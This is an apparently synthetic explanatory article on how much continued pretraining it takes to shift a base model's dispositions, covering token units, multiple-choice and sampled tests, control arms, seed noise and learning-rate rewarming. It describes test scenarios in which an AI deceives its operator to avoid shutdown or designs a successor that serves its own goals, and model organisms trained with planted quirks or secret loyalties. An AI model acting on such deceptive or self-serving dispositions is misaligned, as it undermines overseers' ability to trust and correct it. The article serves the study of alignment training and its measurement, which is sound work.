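# How many tokens of continued pretraining it takes to shift a base model's dispositions

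## Continued pretraining, dispositions and the ways to state a token budget

Continued pretraining is the further training of a finished language model on new text, with its original training objective. Developers use it to add a language, to make a general model better at code or finance, and to bring an old model up to date. More recently, researchers have used it to change how a model tends to behave, including which political positions it leans towards, how it talks, and whether it picks the honest option when a dishonest one would be more advantageous. It is still unclear how much text such a change takes, and how that amount compares with the trillions of words in the model's original training data.

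### Tokens, base models and the learning rate

A language model processes and generates text in units called tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens, using a fixed list of possible pieces. It keeps most common words whole and breaks unusual strings into many small pieces. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses this fragmentation as a rough measure of how far a string is from ordinary training text. A nominal conversion for English is 1.3 tokens per word (*Reading Without a Reader*, 2026), so a billion tokens is about 770 million words. Tokenizers differ, so the same documents can have different token counts for different models.

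A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token. At every position in a text it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_N \mid x_0,\dots,x_{N-1})\right],$$

which is the average surprise at the token that really came next. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. Nothing in this objective asks for helpfulness or good manners. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may write nine more questions, because exam papers look like that.

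Training changes the parameters in small steps. In the simplest version, each step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_k),$$

where $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. (The optimizers in real use are more elaborate, but $\eta$ does the same job in them.) Developers do not hold it constant. In the standard schedule, which Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, describe, the rate climbs in a straight line over roughly the first 0.1% to 0.5% of training and then follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak.

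A released base model usually sits at the bottom of that curve, and whoever resumes training has to choose a learning rate. Under the simple rule above, the same text with the same gradient moves the parameters ten times as far at the peak rate as at the final one. A token count therefore doesn't fully describe what happened to the model unless the learning rate is also given.

### Between pretraining and post-training

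Model developers usually divide training into three stages. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. Midtraining keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the typical change as a move from general web text to a higher-quality mixture while the learning rate drops to nearly zero. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through example conversations, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning.

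Training stages differ greatly in size, and the ratios between them vary by model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, whose training data is public, had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training. The midtraining figure includes 50 billion tokens used to extend the length of text the model can handle. For the smaller SmolLM3, the paper gives 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion. Midtraining was thus about 2.5% as large as pretraining for Olmo 3 7B and 40% as large for SmolLM3.

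The literature does not agree on where midtraining ends and continued pretraining begins. "Midtraining" is a recent term, which *OctoThinker* (2025) traces to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) treats continued pretraining as the limiting case of midtraining in which no general text remains in the mix. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent and continuity. In its account, midtraining continues the original learning-rate schedule and deliberately blends in the old data, whereas continued pretraining takes the existing model as given. However, Ibrahim and colleagues mix old data into their runs and still call the result continual pretraining, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses "midtraining"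 for runs on base models that other organisations had already released.

The exact definition of continued pretraining matters little for counting tokens. The runs all train an existing base model on new text with the next-token objective, which is continued pretraining in the broad sense, whether or not old data is mixed in. A midtraining stage inside a developer's own pipeline is similar enough for its evidence to be relevant, though the learning rate may have been quite different.

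A network that trains only on new text tends to lose some of what it learned before, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Developers counter it with replay, which means mixing some of the original pretraining data into the new text. When the token budget is fixed, replay reduces the amount of new text the model trains on. Ibrahim and colleagues give an example with two datasets of 100 billion tokens each. Without replay, the model trains on all of the first and then all of the second. With 5% replay, the second phase has 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones, so the total stays at 200 billion and 5 billion new tokens go unused. Experiments on dispositions often use far more than 5%. Baines and colleagues mix their documents one to one with replay data, so half of each run is unrelated to the behaviour they want to change.

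### Knowledge, style and values

Continued pretraining can change a model in at least three ways that are easy to confuse. It can add knowledge, so that a model trained on a company's records can state that the company moved its head office to Leeds. It can change style, so that the model writes in clipped sentences or swears. It can also change a value-laden disposition, which is a stable tendency in what the model chooses when something is at stake. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests for value-laden dispositions. In one of its questions, an AI system is designing its own successor and must decide whether the successor will serve the developers' stated goals or the system's own.

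People can change their style without changing their values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends while holding the same values. Knowledge can also stay the same while values differ, and there is direct evidence of this in models. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned two versions of it. One version mostly followed the charter and the other mostly chased profit, yet both recited and endorsed the charter at about the same rate in conversation, so testing what they knew or professed would have missed the difference.

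A base model has no single character that could hold a value. It continues text in whatever voice the text suggests. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it in a particular role. Shifting a base model's disposition means shifting that distribution.

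Of the three, knowledge seems to need a lot of text because a model can't work out arbitrary facts, such as where a particular company has its head office, from general reading. Each new fact needs its own text, and repeating a single sentence isn't enough. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement of a fact did much worse on questions that required them to use it than models that had seen the fact restated, turned into questions and extended to its implications. So a token budget for knowledge should grow with both the number of facts and the number of versions of each.

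Changing a base model's style seems to take few tokens, because nearly every token of the new text carries some information about style and the model has already seen most registers. The superficial alignment hypothesis generalises this idea, holding that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. Its best-known support is a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which training on 1,000 examples made a base model good at following instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the hypothesis more precise by defining it in terms of the length of the shortest program that can reach a chosen score on a task using the model's weights. On some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough.

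Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising well past the first thousand examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues themselves find that getting the best performance from a base model, as opposed to a post-trained one, can take programs of megabytes or gigabytes. All of this evidence concerns tasks, so a figure for translation or school mathematics can't be taken as a figure for a disposition such as honesty.

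Values are the hard case, because there are arguments that shifting them takes few tokens and arguments that it takes many. Few may be enough if the relevant traits are already in the base model and only need adjusting. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for traits such as malice and sycophancy in successive snapshots of Olmo 3 7B. They took the model's internal activations when a prompt called for the trait, subtracted the activations when a prompt called for its opposite, and checked whether adding this difference, or direction, back in made the output more malicious or more sycophantic. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, roughly 13 billion tokens, and directions from early snapshots still worked on the post-trained model. If continued pretraining only has to strengthen an existing trait,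 it may not need much text. But a direction that works when researchers add it is only evidence that the model can represent malice, and doesn't show how readily the model acts on it unprompted.

A value may take more tokens to instill because it has to govern situations that the training documents never describe, and because it usually has conditions attached. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), a small model learned a simple grammatical rule from a few hundred example sentences but needed thousands for a more complex one. This is only a faint analogy, since grammar in a tiny model is very different from honesty in a large one, but it would be surprising if "never deceive the user" and "keep confidences except where someone is in danger" took the same number of tokens.

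### Six ways to state one dose

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters has trained on 15 trillion tokens, and someone continues its pretraining for 1 billion more. Half of these tokens are replay and half are new documents, which average 2,000 tokens each and which the model reads once. We can state this token budget in any of these ways.

| Unit | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Target tokens | 1 billion minus 500 million of replay | 500 million |
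| Documents | 500 million ÷ 2,000 | 250,000 |
| Passes over the same text | each document read once | 1 |
| Tokens per parameter | 500 million ÷ 8 billion | 0.0625 |
| Share of the run | 500 million ÷ 1 billion | 50% |
| Share of all training | 500 million ÷ 15.001 trillion | about 0.0033% |

Every line is correct, but the fifth and sixth would give very different impressions if read alone. If the original training had processed text at a steady rate for a hundred days, the target documents would have taken just under five minutes at that rate.

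Target tokens are the simplest unit, as long as the count excludes replay. Calling this example "a billion-token run" would double the stated dose. Documents are a better unit if what matters is how many separate times an idea appears in training, but the count depends heavily on document length. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues generated average around 740 tokens, so 500 million tokens would be about 680,000 documents.

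The number of passes matters because a budget of 500 million tokens can include repeated text. Ten passes over 25,000 documents would fill the same budget with a tenth of the text. The model does learn something from extra passes, since accuracy in the grammar experiment rose with further passes over the same sentences. But it is doubtful that it learns the same thing as it would from fresh text, because repeated statements worked poorly in the research on facts.

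Tokens per parameter adjusts a token budget for the size of the model. The unit comes from research on efficient pretraining, where about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Recent production models use hundreds or thousands, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). The invented model had 1,875 tokens per parameter before continued pretraining added a sixteenth of a token per parameter. The same corpus gives different values for models of different sizes. Faroz (2025), in *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models*, cites the ChipNeMo chip-design models, for which 23.1 billion tokens came to 3.3 per parameter at 7 billion parameters and 0.33 at 70 billion. It is not obvious that a larger model needs proportionally more tokens to shift its dispositions.

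The two shares answer different questions. Share of the run describes what the model was reading at the time, and it falls as replay rises. Share of all training compares the new text with everything that went before, and it depends on a number the experimenter did not choose. The real run closest to the invented one shows how much this can matter. Tice and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model for 1 billion tokens, again half synthetic documents and half replay. In target tokens, the dose is identical to the invented one, and in tokens per parameter it is nearly so, at 0.072. But their model had seen only 550 billion tokens beforehand, so the target text makes up about 0.09% of all its training, some 27 times the share in the invented case. (They describe the run as the final 1% of base-model training; on their own token counts, it is closer to 0.2%.)

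### Why the numbers are puzzling

The simplest theory of influence is that each text counts in proportion to its length. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, build a formal version into their account of training as data compression, in which a model that has trained on several datasets reflects an average of them weighted by size. For original text of $N_0$ tokens and target text of $N_1$ tokens, with $p_0$ and $p_1$ the rates at which each would lead the model to some behaviour, that gives

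$$p = \frac{N_0\,p_0 + N_1\,p_1}{N_0 + N_1}.$$

In the invented run, if the original text leads the model to choose a deceptive option 40% of the time and the new documents alone would bring that to zero, the formula gives a weighted average of 39.9987%. No practical test could detect a change that small. Halving the rate would take 15 trillion tokens of new documents, as many as the original corpus contains.

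Yet some experiments, including the run by Tice and colleagues, report large shifts from doses of this order. The formula leaves out the order in which the model reads the data, the learning rate at the time, and how little of the original 15 trillion tokens may have touched on the behaviour in question. One of these omissions may explain the gap, in which case total training is the wrong denominator. A less comfortable possibility is that the denominator is right and the tests are measuring something shallower than a disposition.

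## How a change in a base model's dispositions is measured

How the experimenter frames a question largely determines whether a test measures a disposition or something shallower. A base model has no character of its own, so its answer to "Would you deceive your operator to avoid being shut down?" will probably be yes if the question seems to come from a thriller and no if it seems to come from a software company's help page. The experimenter has to choose a character and a format in advance, and the result holds for that character in that format.

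### Comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers

The cheapest method never lets the model write anything. The experimenter ends the prompt just before the answer and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to two fixed continuations. In the test that Tice and colleagues built, the prompt opens with "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", describes a situation, lists two actions labelled A and B, and stops after "Answer: (". If B is the misaligned action, the score is

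$$s = \frac{p(\text{B})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}.$$

A cruder version takes the more likely letter as the model's answer. Both versions avoid sampling noise and need no grader, and the probabilities can show a small shift well before the more likely letter changes. But both versions cover only two options that the experimenter wrote, and the model might never have produced either one unprompted.

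Small base models also answer multiple-choice questions poorly, so Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice in the midtraining of all their models. This is twice the number of tokens of alignment documents in their late-stage runs. The practice probably makes the measurements more consistent, but it also means the tested models are not quite plain base models.

The order of the options also affects the score. Suppose a model has no preference between the two actions but puts 60% of its probability on whichever option comes first. It scores 60% misaligned when the misaligned action is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. If continued pretraining removes this habit, a test that uses only one order shows a 10-point change even though the model's values haven't changed. Averaging over both orders gives 50% before and after.

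Prompt wording causes a similar problem, so Tice and colleagues used four wordings, each in both orders, for a total of eight prompts. For their baseline model, the standard error across the eight was about 2 points, which implies that scores on individual prompts had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points.

An undecided model and one whose answers don't depend on the question both average 50%, so the average score can't distinguish them. Tice and colleagues seem to have run into this problem in their personality tests. A model trained with most AI-related text filtered out scored higher on traits such as psychopathy than the unfiltered model. They attribute this to the filtered model having learned little about how AI systems behave, which left its answers closer to chance.

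### Sampling in character

Alternatively, the experimenter can set up a character in the prompt, let the model write, and have a person or another model grade the output. The output is closer to what a user would see, and it can reveal behaviour that a list of options might omit.

However, the result depends heavily on which character the prompt describes. Even after post-training, the baseline model of Tice and colleagues chose misaligned actions 41% of the time when the prompt called it an AI assistant, and 34% when the prompt called it a helpful, honest and harmless one. This seven-point difference is larger than some of the shifts that researchers hope to detect.

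Sampling also adds randomness. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, largest on the smallest tests, where one more correct answer out of 30 raises the score by about 3 points. This is fairly easy to fix with more questions and samples. Answers that no grader can parse are a worse problem, because their share may differ between the models being compared.

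### Light instruction tuning before the test

Baines and colleagues avoid some of this by giving every model the same short course of instruction tuning, 100 million tokens long, before testing it. The model then has an assistant character and usually answers questions.

Instruction tuning a model before measuring it adds another round of training. Any values in the instruction examples will influence every arm of the experiment and may erase a weak shift before anyone measures it. Comparisons between arms remain fair because the tuning is identical, but they show only how much of the shift survived tuning. An amount of continued pretraining that shifted the base model slightly can therefore appear to have had no effect.

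Baines and colleagues then add a stage of task tuning on 8,192 examples of assigning crews to trading runs. In every example, following the fictional charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice, so the examples teach the task without favouring either motive. The researchers test the model on cases where the two motives lead to different choices.

### Control arms

A replay-only arm gets the same number of tokens of ordinary text and no target documents. It separates the effect of the documents from that of further training, which can change a model on its own. Tice and colleagues didn't include this arm for their continued-pretraining runs, which they compared with a baseline that stopped a billion tokens earlier. They also trained models on documents about misaligned AI, and these shifted in the opposite direction after the same amount of training, so further training alone can't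 explain both results.

A replay-only arm is not a sufficient control when the documents also teach the model what the test is about. In Baines and colleagues' smallest run on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the models were tested after 1 million tokens of midtraining and the light instruction tuning, but before any task tuning. The model trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew 29% of the time, compared with 8% for the replay-only model. But the model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the charter's crew 27% of the time, so the 21-point gap is not good evidence that the charter documents shifted the model's values.

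The models differed mostly in how often they gave a usable answer, so most of the apparent shift was the model learning how to do the task. Graders could not parse 78% of the replay-only model's answers, compared with 25% of the charter model's and 15% of the profit model's. Among usable answers, the charter's crew got 39% with the charter model, 36% with the replay-only model and 32% with the profit model.

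Comparing against a model trained on the opposite value also helps researchers tell a changed disposition from greater alertness to the topic. Training on thousands of documents about AI deception may make a model more alert to deception, whichever side the documents take. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) suggests this explanation for its own chat tests, where models trained on aligned documents and models trained on misaligned documents both scored at or above the baseline model, which was trained on neither.

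The gap between opposite arms is the sum of two shifts, so the replay-only arm is still needed to measure each shift separately. The two sets of documents should also be as alike as possible. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) generated four corpora from the same 1,625 scenarios of people using AI assistants, with the same genres and outlines. The corpora differed only in the users' motive, which was to help others, exploit them, advance themselves fairly, or just finish a task.

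They also trained control models on emotionally charged stories of fortune and misfortune that were nobody's fault, to test whether gloomy text alone made a model suspicious. It did not. The control models portrayed users as manipulative in about 4% of their descriptions, compared with 36% for the model trained on exploitative users.

Questions on held-out topics, which the training documents don't cover, help check whether a model has only memorised scenarios. If the documents describe an AI that declines to copy itself to another server, and a test question describes the same situation, the model may only be repeating what the documents said. Tice and colleagues generated no documents for 1,503 of their 4,174 questions. End-to-end training on misaligned-AI documents was followed by a 6-point rise in misaligned answers, but the rise disappeared on those 1,503 questions. The check is partial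 because the same model wrote all the questions in the same format, so a shift that carries over to new topics may still not carry over beyond multiple-choice questions.

### Damage that looks like a shift

Training can also simply make a model worse, and a worse model can look like one with different values. Suppose a base model picks the deceptive option 30% of the time, and a careless continued run leaves it answering one question in five at random. Its new rate is

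$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 34\%.$$

The model now seems 4 points more deceptive, though its answers haven't changed on the questions it still understands. Had it started at 70%, the same damage would have made it seem 4 points more honest. Random answering can only move a two-option score towards 50%, so it could explain a small shift in that direction, but not the fall from 45% to 9% that Tice and colleagues report for aligned documents.

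Experimenters usually check for damage with standard capability tests, but these may not be sensitive enough, according to Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note that Daniel Tan and colleagues posted on LessWrong in June 2026. A model organism here is a model that researchers have trained to have some trait, often a flaw such as a secret loyalty, in order to study it.

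The team compared published model organisms with the models they came from. Almost all the organisms scored lower than their source models on preference coherence, a 0-to-1 measure of how decisively a model chooses between outcomes. Most also followed instructions less well and were worse at predicting ordinary web text. Yet most did well on MMLU, a broad test of exam-style knowledge, so a researcher who checked only MMLU would have found little wrong.

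Some of the models also recited their training documents. One group of models had trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of their 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned the system or its fictional laboratory, although nothing in the prompt introduced it. The team examined 300 of these mentions and judged that 41% had no connection to the prompt. About half of the unconnected mentions also described the model's planted quirk as established fact. A grader looking for a change in disposition could easily count such recitation as behaviour.

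Commenters on the note thought "fried" was too strong a word. One argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, and that web-text prediction is a poor measure of instruction-tuned models. A developer of some of the organisms attributed their broken reasoning to training them without reasoning in a new chat format. These objections are reasonable, and they limit what the note shows about base models, since every organism in it started from a post-trained model. But the objection about web text mostly doesn't apply to base models, which are trained to predict such text, so a rise in their loss on ordinary text is among the more direct signs of damage. The leakage also seems more general, since another commenter reported finding it in many other public organisms.

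### Telling a small shift from noise

Take a base model that chooses the deceptive option on 45% of 600 questions before continued pretraining and on 42% afterwards. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{600} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{600}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 points. The shift is about one standard error. Two models with identical tendencies would differ by at least this much about three times in ten. Making 3 points worth two standard errors takes around 2,200 questions per model, and an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, takes around 4,300.

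Asking both models the same questions can reduce the standard error of the difference. If their answers differ on only 10% of the questions, 6.5% in one direction and 3.5% in the other, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, less than half the 3-point shift. Questions that are not independent raise the standard error. Baines and colleagues base some of their finer comparisons on 600 decisions per bar, but warn that one response can contain two of them. If every response held two decisions that always agreed, the 600 would count as only 300 independent decisions, and the standard error in the example would be 4 points.

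All of this treats the two trained models as fixed. A second run with another random seed, which changes the document order among other things, would produce a slightly different model, and adding test questions doesn't reduce that variation. The published estimate closest to a continued run comes from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which finished the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times on different data. The average score over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the three runs. Scores on single tasks varied more, with one commonsense test ranging from 63.1 to 64.8.

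*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 3-billion-parameter model. The model's average score stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 across three seeds, but the effect of the treatment on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. With only one seed, the researchers could have reported either a small harm or a small benefit.

Estimates of the variation between runs are higher for fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances over five seeds equivalent to standard deviations of 0.3 to 4.3 points, depending on the task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-item benchmark. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured the nearest thing to a disposition, cognitive biases,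 in models fine-tuned on the same data with three seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but averages over the seeds were more stable.

Baines and colleagues' control arms provide another rough estimate. Their four replay-only versions of the 12-billion-parameter model differ only in how much unrelated text they were trained on. After identical task tuning, they chose the charter's crew 21%, 29%, 18% and 22% of the time, with no trend as the amount of text rose. The standard deviation across the four is nearly 5 percentage points, while sampling error on 3,000 decisions is under 1 point. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the rates range from 26% to 43%.

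If differences between seeds add a modest standard deviation of 2 points per run to the earlier example, the standard error of the difference with one run per arm rises from 2.9 to about 4 points. With unlimited questions, it would still be 2.8. Three runs per arm would reduce the part due to seeds to 1.6.

Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, and Baines and colleagues mostly did too, since each extra run is expensive. Tice and colleagues' error bars cover variation in prompt wording but not between seeds. They cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, which seems right for averages over many benchmarks but doubtful for a single narrow test. On any of these estimates, seed variation is too small to explain a shift of 30 or 40 points, but it could explain a 5-point shift from a single pair of runs.

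### How the measure changes the apparent budget

Estimates of the tokens needed can be quite different for the same models, depending on the comparison. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma runs of Baines and colleagues, the table below shows how many percentage points more often the charter-trained model chose the charter's crew than each comparison model did. "Before" and "after" refer to the task tuning.

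| Midtraining tokens | Against replay-only, before | Against profit-trained, before | Against replay-only, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 2 | −3 |
| 5 million | 29 | 7 | 10 |
| 19 million | 28 | 9 | 31 |
| 50 million | 31 | 14 | 43 |

Before task tuning, a million tokens produces most of the effect relative to replay-only models, and further text adds little. Relative to the profit-trained models, the effect is negligible at 1 million tokens and still growing at 50 million. After task tuning, there is no effect at 1 million tokens, a 10-point effect at 5 million that is doubtful given how much the control arms vary, and a clear effect at 19 million. The number of tokens required could therefore be reported as 1 million or 19 million. The larger figure is more credible for a change in motive, because task tuning had taught every arm to give a usable answer before that effect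 was measured.

A model's stated beliefs can also differ from its actions. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, which had already been through post-training, on a fixed number of tokens and varied the share that came from documents about exploitative users from 0% to 100%. At 1%, the model endorsed the documents' claims about users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

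The models also played a trust game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a stranger. The amount sent is tripled, and the stranger may return some of it. The model trained on the 1% mixture sent $4.38, and the one trained only on the documents sent $3.51. A second corpus about exploitative users, with descriptions of the assistant's own behaviour suppressed, gave the same 64.4% endorsement at 1%, but the corresponding models sent $5.41 and $4.88. Anyone estimating a token budget from endorsement alone would treat the two corpora as equivalent.

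Models that made the same forecast about a partner still treated that partner differently. When the partner was an AI-assistant user with a record of ten fair exchanges, models trained on helpful users and models trained on exploitative users both expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10. Those trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, while those trained on exploitative users sent about $3.70.

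Free conversation may miss a difference that shows up in choices, as it did for the two charter-trained models that endorsed the charter equally but followed it to different degrees. Tests of agentic action, in which the model carries out a task over many steps, can require extra training first. When Kumar and colleagues put their models into a simulated fishery, some wrote documents instead of making moves, so the researchers gave every arm, including the original model, 100 steps of reinforcement learning on using tools. OpenAI ran its agentic tests after a full course of reasoning training and found no difference between models that still differed on multiple-choice questions. If an agentic test shows no effect, the dose may have been too small, or the training needed to make the test possible may have removed an earlier shift.

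## Learning-rate rewarming and re-decay

A continued run that keeps a finished model's low final learning rate moves the parameters only slightly with each batch. Raising the rate at the start of the run (rewarming) and lowering it again before the end (re-decay) moves the parameters much further for the same number of tokens.

### The summed learning rate

Most language models are trained with the AdamW optimizer, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. A typical step is therefore about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is a rough limit on how far a parameter can move during a run.

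Suppose a run has 250 steps of 4 million tokens each, or a billion tokens in total. If the rate falls in a straight line from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to zero, its average is half the starting value, and the sum is

$$250 \times 1.5 \times 10^{-4} = 0.0375.$$

If the experimenter instead holds the rate at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, a tenth of that starting value, the sum is

$$250 \times 3 \times 10^{-5} = 0.0075.$$

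Both runs use a billion tokens, but their summed learning rates differ by a factor of five. On this measure, the low-rate run would need 5 billion tokens to match the high-rate run.

The sum is only a rough guide to behaviour. Steps in different directions partly cancel, so two runs with equal sums can end at different distances from the starting point. The sum also depends on batch size. With 1 million tokens per step, the same billion tokens would take 1,000 steps, and both sums would quadruple. Distance also doesn't determine how much behaviour changes. A model may change its answer to a question about deception after a small movement in one direction but keep it after a large movement in another.

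### Adaptation and forgetting at different peak rates

The first experiments on rewarming language models used far more text than any study of dispositions. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, started from Pythia 410M, a small open model trained on 300 billion tokens of an English collection called the Pile. They continued its training on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources, without replay. They raised the learning rate to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the original peak of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of the new peak. By the end, each higher peak had produced a lower loss on SlimPajama and a higher loss on the Pile.

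Ibrahim and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested the same three peak learning rates on their own 405-million-parameter model and added a larger change of data, from the Pile to 200 billion tokens of German web text. Higher peaks again brought more adaptation and more forgetting, but the differences were small. The choice of new data mattered much more. At the original peak, training on SlimPajama lowered the SlimPajama loss from 2.70 to 2.50 and raised the Pile loss from 2.17 to 2.44, while training on German raised the Pile loss to 3.56.

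A model with about 10 billion parameters behaved similarly. Its SlimPajama loss fell from 2.24 to 2.00, and its Pile loss rose from 1.75 to 1.98, slightly less than in the small model. Ibrahim and colleagues ran each condition with one seed, so small differences between the runs could be due to chance.

They also trained two models without re-decay, one held at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and one rewarmed to $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and held there. The low-rate model forgot the least in both settings, and on German it also learned the least, as its summed rate would suggest. But on SlimPajama it learned more than the high-rate model, whose summed rate was about ten times as large. The models that rewarmed and then re-decayed learned more than either. A high rate moves the model quickly but keeps it bouncing around a good solution, and lowering the rate lets it settle, which reduces the loss. The summed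 rate therefore doesn't fully predict the effect of training, even when that effect is measured only by loss.

These results are hard to apply to a run of a billion tokens. In most of these experiments, the learning rate rose over the first 1% of the new data, or about 3 billion tokens for SlimPajama. On that schedule, the continued run of Tice and colleagues would have ended a third of the way through this rise. Gupta and colleagues found that a model kept at a constant rate had the lowest SlimPajama loss for the first 100 billion tokens, and that the rewarmed models overtook it later. The ranking of schedules can therefore depend on when the experimenter stops. This doesn't show that short runs should avoid rewarming, because the rewarmed models were still at high rates when they trailed, and a short run can fit the whole rise and fall into the tokens it has.

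The length of the warm-up made little difference to the loss after 50 billion tokens. Both teams tried warm-ups lasting 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the planned run. Starting at the full rate caused a temporary spike in the loss, and it is unclear whether a billion-token run would be long enough for such a spike to fade.

### The cost of rewarming itself

Rewarming the learning rate causes some forgetting even without new text. Both teams rewarmed a model while continuing to train it on the Pile, and the Pile loss still rose. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, rewarming to the original peak raised the loss by up to 0.1, compared with up to 0.35 when the new text was SlimPajama. At twice the original peak, the figures were 0.2 and 0.45. If the effects of rewarming and new text add, rewarming accounts for a little under a third of the early rise in loss at the original peak and nearly half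 at twice the peak. The models did not recover quickly, even though they were training on a familiar kind of text.

This is another reason to include a replay-only control arm trained on the same schedule as the treated model. If experimenters compared the treated model with the untouched base model instead, they would attribute the effects of rewarming to the documents. The error would be largest at high learning rates, where the documents also have the most influence.

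### Replay and forgetting

Replay repairs much of this damage with little downside. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the share of replayed data while holding total tokens fixed. The table gives the final losses of the 405-million-parameter model, which had a Pile loss of 2.17 before continued training.

| Replay share | Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
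|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not run | not run | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |

With 1% replay, the model's loss on the Pile rose only a third as much after training on SlimPajama as it did without replay, and a little under half as much after training on German. The loss on the new text barely changed. Even 50% replay raised the loss on SlimPajama by only 0.04, although it removed 150 billion tokens of new text. A model trained from scratch on both collections, using twice as much computation as the continued run, reached a loss of 2.17 on the Pile and 2.53 on SlimPajama, almost the same as the model with 50% replay.

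Replay may interfere more with new training when the aim is to change a disposition than when it is to teach a language. English text doesn't contradict German text, so a model can improve at one while training on the other. But if the original mix contains many stories about scheming robots, replaying it will work against new documents about honest ones. The size of this effect will depend on how much of the replayed text touches on the behaviour, which can't be determined from the replay share alone.

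Replay also changes which learning rates are practical. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models with 6 million parameters moved from English to Spanish. Each model trained for as many steps as it needed to reach a fixed Spanish loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting but needed more steps, with diminishing returns as the rate fell. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and reach the target quickly without the usual forgetting. Of all the work on rewarming, this experiment comes closest to measuring how many tokens a given change takes, and the number depends on the learning rate.

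### Schedules that avoid rewarming

Rewarming does damage of its own, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tried "infinite" schedules, in which the learning rate rises only once, then falls to a moderate value and stays there for as long as new text arrives. To produce a finished model, the developer makes a copy and quickly lowers its learning rate to the minimum. Training on the next dataset resumes from the version before that drop. On three successive 100-billion-token samples of SlimPajama, these schedules performed about as well as repeated cosine schedules. The type of text didn't change between samples, so there was little reason to expect forgetting.

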